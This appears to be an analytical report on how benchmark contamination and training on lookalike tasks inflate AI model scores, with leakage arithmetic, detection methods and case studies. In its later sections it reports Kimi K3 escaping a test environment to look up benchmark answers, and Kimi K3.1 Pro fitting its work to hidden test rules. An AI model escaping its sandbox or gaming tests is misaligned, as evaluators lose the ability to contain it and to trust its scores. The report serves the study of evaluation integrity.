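Mercor tried to base APEX-Agents on real jobs. According to *APEX-Agents* (2026), the company asked professionals how they divided their time, sorted their core activities into 18 categories, and gave the results to the people writing the benchmark. OpenAI took the tasks in GDPval from 44 occupations in large sectors of the economy. A developer who had never heard of either test but wanted a model to do legal or financial work would commission some very similar tasks.

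Coding tasks used for training can resemble benchmark tasks because both can be built the same way. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline called SWE-rebench, which starts with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. It keeps those where a test fails before the change and passes after it, leaving 21,336 tasks. The researchers used this pipeline to build a benchmark, but Kourabi and Patel expect developers to make training tasks in much the same way. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub.

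If developers buy data mainly for its value at work, their purchases should extend well beyond the jobs that benchmarks cover. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how much ground lies outside. The company compared 29 benchmarks with the official list of American occupations, and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Coverage was high in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, and low among healthcare practitioners, at 12 of 89. (Mercor sells data for the gaps, so it has a reason to count strictly.)

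Developers' known spending fits both explanations. Code is in the greatest demand, and it is both the kind of work that benchmarks cover best and one of the most profitable for AI companies. Kourabi and Patel also report rising spending on photography, music and design, which is harder to explain as preparation for well-known benchmarks. But some datasets are sold as "T-Bench 2.0-style", which is harder to explain except as benchmark preparation.

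Developers' motives matter for judging whether they behaved badly, but the breadth of the training matters more for interpreting a score. Practice on terminal tasks will probably help a model on Terminal-Bench whether its developer wanted to help system administrators or to top the ranking. A high score on a sample of a job's tasks shows how well the model does the whole job if the training covered all of it, but overstates how well the model does the rest if the training covered only the kinds of task that make good test items.

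### What developers disclose

Developers disclose the most about the data they try to remove. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI said it had searched the training text for passages that overlapped with its benchmarks, but a bug had left some of them in and retraining the model would have cost too much. Vendors such as Mercor offer a similar assurance that none of their training tasks appear in the test.

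This kind of filtering targets leaked test items, but it can miss versions that are worded differently and isn't designed to catch tasks that are merely similar. A filter strict enough to remove every task resembling SWE-bench would also remove most of the useful training tasks on fixing bugs, so developers can't be expected to use one.

Outsiders can't judge the effect of lookalike data without knowing which datasets a developer bought, how many tasks of each kind it used, and how often it used them. The EU's training summaries don't include this detail, and developers have commercial reasons not to volunteer it. Barber and Denain list secrecy about training priorities as one reason developers are bringing more of this work in-house.

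Asking the vendors wouldn't settle the matter either, because a developer can use the same environment for reinforcement learning, as a source of worked examples for fine-tuning, or only as a test. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used the company's environments for each purpose, the founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer".

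## How does exposure to test items or lookalikes raise a score?

Even without seeing the training data, outsiders can work out what each kind of exposure would do to a score. Item leakage is the easiest to calculate. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's items got into a model's training data, and the model answers 95% of those correctly but only 50% of the rest. Its score is

$$0.30 \times 95\% + 0.70 \times 50\% = 63.5\%$$

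Without the leak, the model would have scored 50%, so the leak added 13.5 points. In general, if a share $f$ of the items leaked, and the model correctly answers a share $m$ of the leaked items and a share $c$ of the clean ones, the leak adds $f(m - c)$ to the score.

Leakage therefore helps weak models most. A model that can solve 90% of the clean items gains only 1.5 points from the same leak, which shrinks the gap between the two models from 40 points to 28.

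None of this is visible in the score alone. Someone who knew which items had leaked could compare results on those items with results on the rest, but the comparison would be misleading if the leaked items were easier to begin with.

### How well models remember leaked items

How much a leak raises a model's score depends largely on how well the model has memorised the leaked items. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, researchers pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of the test set from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size. The paper attributes the improvement to superficial memorisation rather than better mathematical ability.

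Leaked items can also have a small effect. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid of, say, houses, pets and drinks. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of its puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The model's score rose from 28.4% before reinforcement learning to only 32.9% after it. Answering 95% of the copied puzzles correctly would alone have given it a score of 47%.

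One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the grader is given the answer but the model is not, so the model learns from a leaked puzzle only when one of its own attempts succeeds. The copies were also most common among the larger puzzles, which are presumably harder. Fine-tuning on a written-out solution teaches the answer more directly.

A model can learn about a test even when its training data contains none of the test's items. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2025) trained a "teacher" model on the answers to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They then trained a tiny "student" model on a separate set of medical questions to match the probabilities the teacher gave each answer. The student scored 74% on GPQA. The same model trained normally scored 26%, which is about what guessing would give. A search of the student's training questions would not have revealed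 the leak. Developers could do this by accident, since they often train models on the output of other models.

### From a few sample items to thousands of lookalikes

Lookalike data can raise a score even if no test items leak. Benchmark makers often publish some sample items to show what the test involves, even if they keep the rest secret. Someone could copy the style from three or four puzzles like the one about Ines, Otto, Mara and Paul.

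The next step is to make more of them. People or language models can write them, but for this kind of puzzle a short program is enough. It puts some names in a random order, which becomes the puzzle's answer, and adds true statements about that order until no other order fits.

A model then attempts every puzzle several times, and a grader keeps the attempts that end with the right name. Developers can fine-tune the model on these solutions or use the puzzles directly as RL environments.

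With enough practice puzzles, the hidden items will contain few surprises. Suppose the benchmark's puzzles follow 1,000 patterns of reasoning, all equally common. The chance that $n$ random practice puzzles all miss a particular pattern is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{n}$$

The share of patterns left uncovered is 37% with 1,000 practice puzzles and 0.7% with 5,000. So a developer with 5,000 puzzles would cover more than 99% of the patterns in the hidden items without seeing those items. If the benchmark had a million patterns, the same 5,000 puzzles would cover only 0.5% of them. A varied test is therefore much harder to prepare for than a uniform one, even if both are equally secret.

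Developers can also select existing text instead of writing new examples. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Comparing every document with every example would take too much computation, so the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise documents that would rank in the top 10%. By default, they kept the highest-scoring documents until these made up a tenth of all the tokens. The selected documents need not contain any test questions, but the benchmark still determines which text the model is trained on.

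### Why filters miss rewritten items

A typical filter removes any training document that shares 13 consecutive words or tokens with a test item. The seating puzzle and the version about trains share no two consecutive words, so no such filter would match them.

Spiesberger and colleagues compared the filtering methods disclosed in nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method that a developer named matched text, and where a release gave the length of a match, it was between 10 and 20 words or tokens. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentioned filtering by meaning, and it didn't describe the method.

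To search by meaning, the researchers converted texts into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They measured the similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, to compare each test item with a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training. They then had a language model judge whether the close matches were duplicates.

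Every item in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks, had semantic duplicates, as did 76% of the problems tested from CodeForces, a programming competition. The match with the closest embedding was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, but 77.5% had a duplicate among their 100 closest matches. This makes duplicates hard to filter out. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60 to 85% were duplicates, so a filter based on similarity alone would have to either miss many duplicates or remove a lot of text that isn't a duplicate.

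About 63% of the CodeForces duplicates, and 43% of the MBPP ones, had the same algorithm as the test question but a different problem statement, so the 76% figure for CodeForces doesn't mean that Olmo had seen that share of the questions. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training example asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The method is the same if you count each 0 as plus one and each 1 as minus one, but the training example doesn't point this out, and noticing it takes some skill.

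So the study's definition of a duplicate covers some of what we would normally call education. But the researchers probably missed many duplicates. They searched only a hundredth of the pretraining data, and when they checked the language model's judgments against their own, its mistakes were mostly failures to recognise a duplicate.

Some developers already check for more than matching text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, looking for matching passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This could catch the puzzle about trains. But it looks for individual matches, so a thousand new ordering puzzles could all pass if none of them matched a test item.

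### What training on rewritten items does to a score

Finding duplicates in training data doesn't show that they raise scores. To test whether they do, Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 extra training on copies or rewritten versions of half the items in a benchmark. They then tested it on that half ("seen"), the other half ("unseen") and a related benchmark.

One experiment used murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Each mystery is based on a tree of facts that lead to the solution, so the researchers could write a new story around the same tree. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced the subject, for instance by turning colours into shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the questions and wrote different Python solutions. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

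| Benchmark and training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, no extra training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
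| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, rewritten | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The most important result is that the MuSR score on the unseen half rose from 66% to 86% after training on new stories. The training data contained no versions of the unseen mysteries, not even reworded ones, so the rewritten mysteries were only lookalikes for that half. They helped about as much there as on the seen half.

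Olmo also scored higher when the worked solutions came from a stronger model. It reached about 86 or 87% with solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on these mysteries, but only 81 to 83% with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84%. This suggests that Olmo was learning how to solve this kind of mystery, not just memorising who did it.

The related benchmark for MuSR was True Detective, another set of mysteries, and Olmo's score on it hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, though they accept that the result is only weak evidence. Olmo's score on True Detective was close to guessing before the extra training, and a test that is far too hard for a model may not show a modest improvement.

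The gains on ZebraLogic were much smaller. Training on exact copies raised the score, but training on reworded puzzles barely helped, and training on puzzles with all three changes lowered the score by almost nine points on both halves. The researchers suspect that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the originals. Olmo had also already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to it. The related benchmark was a set of school science questions, which seems a poor way to detect an improvement in logic.

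Results on MBPP are the best evidence that training on duplicates can produce more than shallow gains. Training on rewritten tasks raised the score on the unseen half of MBPP by 7.2 points and on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, by 11.7 points. Exact copies raised the score on the seen half much more, but did not significantly improve scores on the unseen half or HumanEval. Seeing several correct ways to write a function may teach a model more about programming than seeing one. The 7.2-point gain is less than two standard errors, so its size is uncertain.

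To raise the score, training data had to give practice at the right kind of task, not just cover a similar topic. The researchers also trained Olmo on material whose embeddings were close to those of the test items but which contained no duplicates. The MuSR and MBPP scores barely changed, and the ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%.

### A smaller dose

The extra training in these experiments used only benchmark-like material, whereas a developer would mix it with other data, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a smaller share of such material. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They took 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo's fine-tuning data and replaced 500 of them with rewritten MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on ordinary data alone, or with 500 exact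 duplicates of test items mixed in.

The results below are from after ten passes over the data, with 20 answers to each question.

| Model | Test items | Before | Ordinary data | With rewritten items | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
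| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Models trained on the rewritten mysteries scored 10 or 11 points higher on unseen items than models trained on ordinary data. The evidence is better for the two Qwen models, which already showed a significant gain after five passes. Olmo showed no significant gain at that point, and part of its later advantage came from a drop in the comparison model's score.

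An earlier version of the experiment gave the opposite result for Qwen3. After five passes, the model trained on rewritten mysteries scored 52.0% on unseen items and the model trained on ordinary data scored 59.2%. All the scores from that version are consistent with each model answering the 125 questions once. With so few answers, a seven-point difference could easily be chance, so the later figures are more reliable.

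How realistic the dose is depends on how the material gets into the training data. The estimate comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks are common on the internet, while the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. Rewritten mysteries also made up 5% of the training examples. At that rate, Olmo's full fine-tuning set of about two million examples would include 100,000 of them. So many would be implausible as an accident, but a developer preparing for a test could plausibly have a model write them.

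### What a hidden test set can reveal

A common way to look for leakage in released models is to compare their scores on published items with their scores on hidden items of the same kind. To see what this detects, let $c$ be the score a model would get without any special preparation, $g$ the gain from lookalike data and $l$ the extra gain from leaked items. If lookalikes help equally with both sets, then

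$$\underbrace{(c + g + l)}_{\text{published items}} - \underbrace{(c + g)}_{\text{hidden items}} = l$$

Comparing a model's scores on seen and unseen items misses the gain from lookalikes, because training on them raises both scores by about the same amount. After training on exact copies, Qwen3 scored 34 points higher on seen items than on unseen ones, a gap that anyone making the comparison would have noticed. After training on rewritten mysteries, the gap was 4.7 points, but it had been 4.2 points before any training because the seen items were slightly easier for the model. Scores on both sets had risen by about ten points.

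Comparing scores on published and hidden items doesn't always detect leaked items either. In the first MuSR experiment, exact copies of half the mysteries raised the score on the other half almost as much as on the copied half, so the difference was only 0.6 points. A large gap between published and hidden items is good evidence of leakage, but the lack of a gap doesn't show that a model hasn't been prepared for the test.

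Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each test alongside a related benchmark on which the model already scores well above chance. If only the main score rises, the improvement is probably shallow. Choosing the related benchmark is hard. MBPP and HumanEval both ask for short Python functions, so practice for one may also be practice for the other, and a rise in both scores is weak evidence of improvement on larger programming projects. But if the related benchmark is too different, its score may stay flat because it measures another ability.

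They also recommend continually refreshed benchmarks. New items will protect against leakage, but if they come from the same generator or follow the same patterns as the old ones, practice on lookalikes will help just as much.

### A leaderboard without fixed questions

Chatbot Arena seems to avoid these problems because it has no fixed test. It works like WebDev Arena, except that users can ask about anything, so the questions keep changing.

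Some Chatbot Arena prompts recur from month to month. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined almost 200,000 prompts that Cohere, an AI developer, had received through the site. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Developers receive the prompts their models answer, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

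To find out how useful Arena data is, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of that data. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and used GPT-4o to judge each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to see whether the improvement carried over.

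| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Most of the 26-point gain in ArenaHard win rate must have come from practice on similar prompts. If the model had seen 9% of the ArenaHard prompts and won every one of them, the leakage formula gives a gain of only about 7 points over the original win rate.

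Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena, since MMLU scores did not improve. But MMLU is a poor test of this, because there is little reason to expect practice at answering chat requests to teach a model more law or chemistry. The Arena data consisted of real requests, and training on it may have made the model better at answering real requests in general. A set of chat requests from other users, with human judges, would have been a better comparison. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can more than double a model's win rate on Arena prompts, but not whether the improvement carries over to other users' requests.

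Developers need only a small sample of the prompts to generate similar training data. Some could also test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the highest-rated version can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. If chance makes each version's rating vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. Most of the researchers' proposals to the Arena address such unequal treatment, including a limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. These measures would not stop developers from training on lookalike prompts.

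### Preparing every model equally

If preparation can't be prevented or measured, another option is to give every model the same training just before the test, as Hardt proposes. A model that has already practised should gain little, while one that hasn't should catch up. Suppose one model scores 70% because of heavy practice and another scores 60% without any. If they score 72% and 78% after the same training, the second was probably better all along.

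Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this adjustment to older and newer models on MMLU. Newer models had seemed to score higher for the same amount of pretraining computation, but after the adjustment both groups followed the same curve. The newer models' advantage at a given amount of computation therefore seems to have come from preparation for the test, not from a better general way of learning. Developers could still make better models by using more computation, and the comparison doesn't cover models released since.

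The adjustment also changed the apparent relationship between model size and ability. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models seem to lack it and it appears suddenly in larger ones. Performance on MMLU had looked emergent because models scored near chance until they reached a certain size. After every model had prepared for the test, scores began to rise at much smaller sizes. Some of the small models may have had relevant knowledge but too little practice with multiple-choice questions to use it.

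Preparing models equally can bring two tests of the same ability into closer agreement. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, so they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, the rankings differed when researchers tested the models directly and became much more similar after equal preparation. The paper's preparation method is reinforcement learning at test time. It needs no separate training data, and on a reasoning benchmark it gave more stable results than fine-tuning.

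The shared training has to be extensive enough, though. If one developer has already trained its model on a million tasks, giving every model another thousand will leave most of the difference in place. Testers also need to be able to train the models, which is easy with open models but impossible with closed ones unless their developers allow it.

Even when it works, equal preparation shows which model is best after practice, not how well any of them would handle an unfamiliar problem.

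## How much of current models' scores is due to contamination?

There is no single figure, because contamination (test items getting into training data) varies widely between models and tests. In November 2026, researchers found that one model could write out 96% of a programming benchmark from memory, while another could write out only 7%. Both are open models, and outsiders have to rely on less direct signs for the leading closed models.

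### New tests that match old ones

A model that has memorised part of a test should do worse on a fresh test of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, the data vendor, tested this with GSM8K. Hired writers produced about 1,200 new grade-school word problems without using language models. The researchers checked that the new set, GSM1k, matched GSM8K in steps per problem and in how many problems people could solve.

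Several families of models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. The leading models of the time scored almost the same on both tests.

A matched test works well for detecting leaked items but, like a hidden test set, it can't detect training on similar ones. Hired writers made GSM1k, so a developer that had bought thousands of word problems from such writers may have trained its model on problems very like GSM1k's. A matched test can also leak once someone publishes it, which would make it less useful.

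### Signs of memorisation

Writing a new test is expensive, so researchers have looked for signs that a model was trained on an existing one. The methods they can use depend on their access to the model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes methods that need the model's weights, methods that need its token probabilities, and methods that need only its output.

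One common method of detecting contamination needs only a model's output. Researchers hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) applied this method to six older models, including GPT-4o, using 513 MMLU questions with either one wrong answer or one word of the question hidden. The results suggested that, on average, a model had memorised 72.5% of the questions. But a web search for the same questions found a close match together with the right answer for only 13.8%.

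The 72.5% is probably far too high. The study compares the models with random word guessing, but a fluent reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Wrong answers can be predictable too, for instance if the visible options are 2, 4 and 6. The models reproduced a hidden wrong answer exactly in only 14.2% of cases. The web search could miss contaminated questions because it looked at only five results per question, and a page on the web may not be in a model's training data.

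Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination raised accuracy on science and engineering questions by 5.4 points. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying the accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

The order of the items can provide stronger evidence. A model that has never seen a test file should find the published order of its questions about as probable as any other order. Yonatan Oren and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test in 2023. The tester works out how probable the model finds the published order, then does the same for $n$ random orders. If $k$ of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, then

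$$p = \frac{k + 1}{n + 1}$$

is the chance of so extreme a result without exposure. If none of 99 random orders is as probable as the published one, $p$ is 1%.

The calculation requires token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) tried a version that needs only the model's output, asking models about the original order of the items. Both versions can fail if the developer shuffled the questions before training or if the questions came from scattered web pages. Even a clear positive result shows only that the file was in the training data, not how many points it added to the score.

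Two reviews cast doubt on methods for detecting contamination. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues reviewed 50 papers in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* and found that the methods rest on assumptions that may not hold in other settings. According to Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Erfan Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies and concluded that no method was consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

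*Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) reports tests of several detection methods on mathematics problems. None could reliably tell contaminated problems from clean ones, and combining the methods didn't help much. Mathis suspects that they work better on contamination from fine-tuning than on problems that happened to appear in pretraining data. Mathis also found that contamination raised scores modestly at some difficulty levels but was unlikely to be the main reason for models' recent progress in mathematics.

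So if these methods find no contamination, that is only weak evidence that there is none. A positive result can still be conclusive when a model produces something it could not have guessed.

### Models that write out the rest of the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model will usually continue with more questions in the same format. The researchers checked whether these were real test questions that hadn't appeared in the prompt.

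Under their strict matching rule, an item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. Differences in spacing and capitalization didn't matter, but a paraphrase didn't count. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the task description and the benchmark's own solution in full, so a different working program would not have counted.

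ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, did this for 96.3% of HumanEval. After answering one problem, it wrote out the next four in order, including the benchmark's misspelling of "example" as "examble". On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote were complete matches. The model could hardly have done this without training on the test file.

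Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. The latter two reproduced no complete items from OpenBookQA or the main set of GPQA.

To find out how much the leaked items affected the scores, the researchers marked all of them wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell 16.6 points, from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3.

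### Why these losses overstate the harm

Marking every leaked item wrong corrects the score fairly only if the model would have failed all of them without the leak. That is very unlikely for GSM8K, because DeepSeek and Hy3 score about 85% on it with few leaked items.

A better comparison uses only the items the model did not reproduce. If a share $f$ of the items leaked, and $A$ is the score with those items marked wrong, the model's score on the remaining items is $A/(1-f)$. The last column of the table gives this figure for ERNIE.

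| Benchmark | Items reproduced in full | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Score on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97.3 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86.5 |
| GPQA (main set) | 34.6% | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.9 | 80.6 | 86.5 |

The recalculation lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score by 74 points, but ERNIE scored only about five points lower on the items it had not reproduced than on the whole test. That gap is largest on GPQA, at nine points, where ERNIE scored 50.2% on the items it had not reproduced. The three rival models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the full set, so ERNIE's lead there may well have come entirely from leaked items.

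The same calculation for all 20 benchmarks lowers ERNIE's average by only about one point, which would leave it in first place. This correction is probably too small, because the strict rule misses many leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 questions as HumanEval with more checks, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the reference solution for only 6.1%, so most of them count as clean under the strict rule. On HumanEval, only six items remain for the comparison, which is too few to be useful.

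The real effect on ERNIE's average is therefore probably between 1 and 16.6 points, and whether ERNIE deserves first place depends on the size of that effect. Some of its lead may be genuine, because it also had the highest score on MATH-500, where the researchers found no complete leaks. It scored 74.6% on that test, and the next best model scored 69.2%.

For DeepSeek and Hy3, even these small losses overstate the effect of contamination. WinoGrande, a benchmark about ambiguous pronouns, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. The paper says these matches aren't evidence of leakage but still counts them as wrong. They account for about half a point of each model's loss, so the remaining loss is roughly one point.

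In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that leaderboards publish a second score on any cleaner subset of a test, and the results of leakage checks. A score on the clean items would be more informative than one that counts every leaked item as a failure.

The audit covers only four base models, all open and from Chinese companies. Developers of closed models generally don't offer their base models to the public, so outsiders can't run the same check on them. DeepSeek and Hy3 scored well on these benchmarks with little leakage, so other developers' models don't necessarily resemble ERNIE.

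### Are altered tasks simply harder?

Finished models rarely reproduce benchmark text when prompted, so researchers have tried changing the tasks instead. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and adjusts the tests to match. For example, a changed task may require lowercase filenames.

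*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models:

| Tasks solved | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Altered version | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| Drop in points | 15.8 | 13.3 |

The paper treats these drops as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark, but the altered tasks may just be harder. Suppose every alteration adds one requirement, and a model meets it 81% of the time. A model that solved 83.8% of the original tasks would then solve about 68% of the altered ones, even if it had never seen either set. To produce DeepSeek's drop, it would have to meet the new requirement 82% of the time. The two rates would be similar if the alterations made the tasks harder by a similar amount for every model, but also if both models had practised the original tasks equally, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

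Using lowercase filenames isn't difficult, so a model that fails when a task is altered to require them may be writing the familiar solution out of habit. It may also have overlooked the instruction, as people sometimes do. Researchers could test this by giving both versions of the task to programmers who had seen neither. If the programmers' success rate also fell by about 14 points, memorisation wouldn't be needed to explain the models' drop.

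Rewording a question is less likely to make it harder, but the evidence is mixed. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions, and the average score of six models fell by 5.1 points. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 8.9. With so few questions, chance could account for much of these changes, and GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions in its own words. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something went wrong in the testing.

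The MaxxBench results, which apply to agents working on programming tasks, suggest that a score of 84% on DeepSWE may correspond to 68% on similar work with slightly different requirements. That is useful to someone who wants to use the model, whatever the cause. But an unknown part of the 13 to 16 point drop is due to extra difficulty rather than contamination.

### Rules that only the hidden tests contain

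The evidence of exposure is better for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The benchmark gives an agent written instructions, then checks its work with tests that the agent can't see. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that in 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro stated rules from those hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro still followed the rule.

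*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the study and found hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's reasoning on 9 of 63 tasks and in K3's on 1. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6.

Some of these rules could be good guesses. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks also give ranges for the four voices, so a model might supply them from general knowledge. A laboratory calculation is harder to explain this way. The model had a physical reason to make an extra correction, but omitted it after wrongly concluding that its instructions ruled it out. Its answer without the correction fell within the range the hidden test accepts.

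Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas, so the new behaviour probably came from that later training. The training data may have contained the tests themselves. The model may instead have practised the same tasks, or tasks with the same checks, and learned the rules based on which attempts earned a reward.

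The effect on the score is harder to work out. K3.1 Pro gets 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. If it had solved the nine tasks only by using the hidden rules, its score on the 63 tasks would be 14 points too high. The same inflation on the full benchmark would mean that its corrected score was below GPT-6 Astra's. But it may have failed some of the nine tasks anyway, or solved them without the rules. It may also have used hidden rules on other tasks without stating them.

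Models can also find the answers during a test. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Checking the training data would not reveal this.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Closed models show signs of leakage too. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a more reliable version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and it became a standard part of model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped using the benchmark because of leaked solutions and faulty tests (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

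OpenAI had examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because a strong model often failed them. It found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected working programs. OpenAI also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the original human-written fixes without searching for them. Its examples came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

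The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only a particular version of a correct fix, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, while one that works out its own will often fail. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so differences between the top-ranked models could depend heavily on which fixes they remember. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many points the leaked fixes were worth, and a model that can reproduce a fix may not have needed it to solve the problem.

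OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it came out, the leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith see a striking contrast between contaminated and contamination-resistant tests, but they admit that the new tasks are also longer and harder. Difficulty now seems to explain much of the gap, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. Leakage from those tasks may have contributed to the rise.

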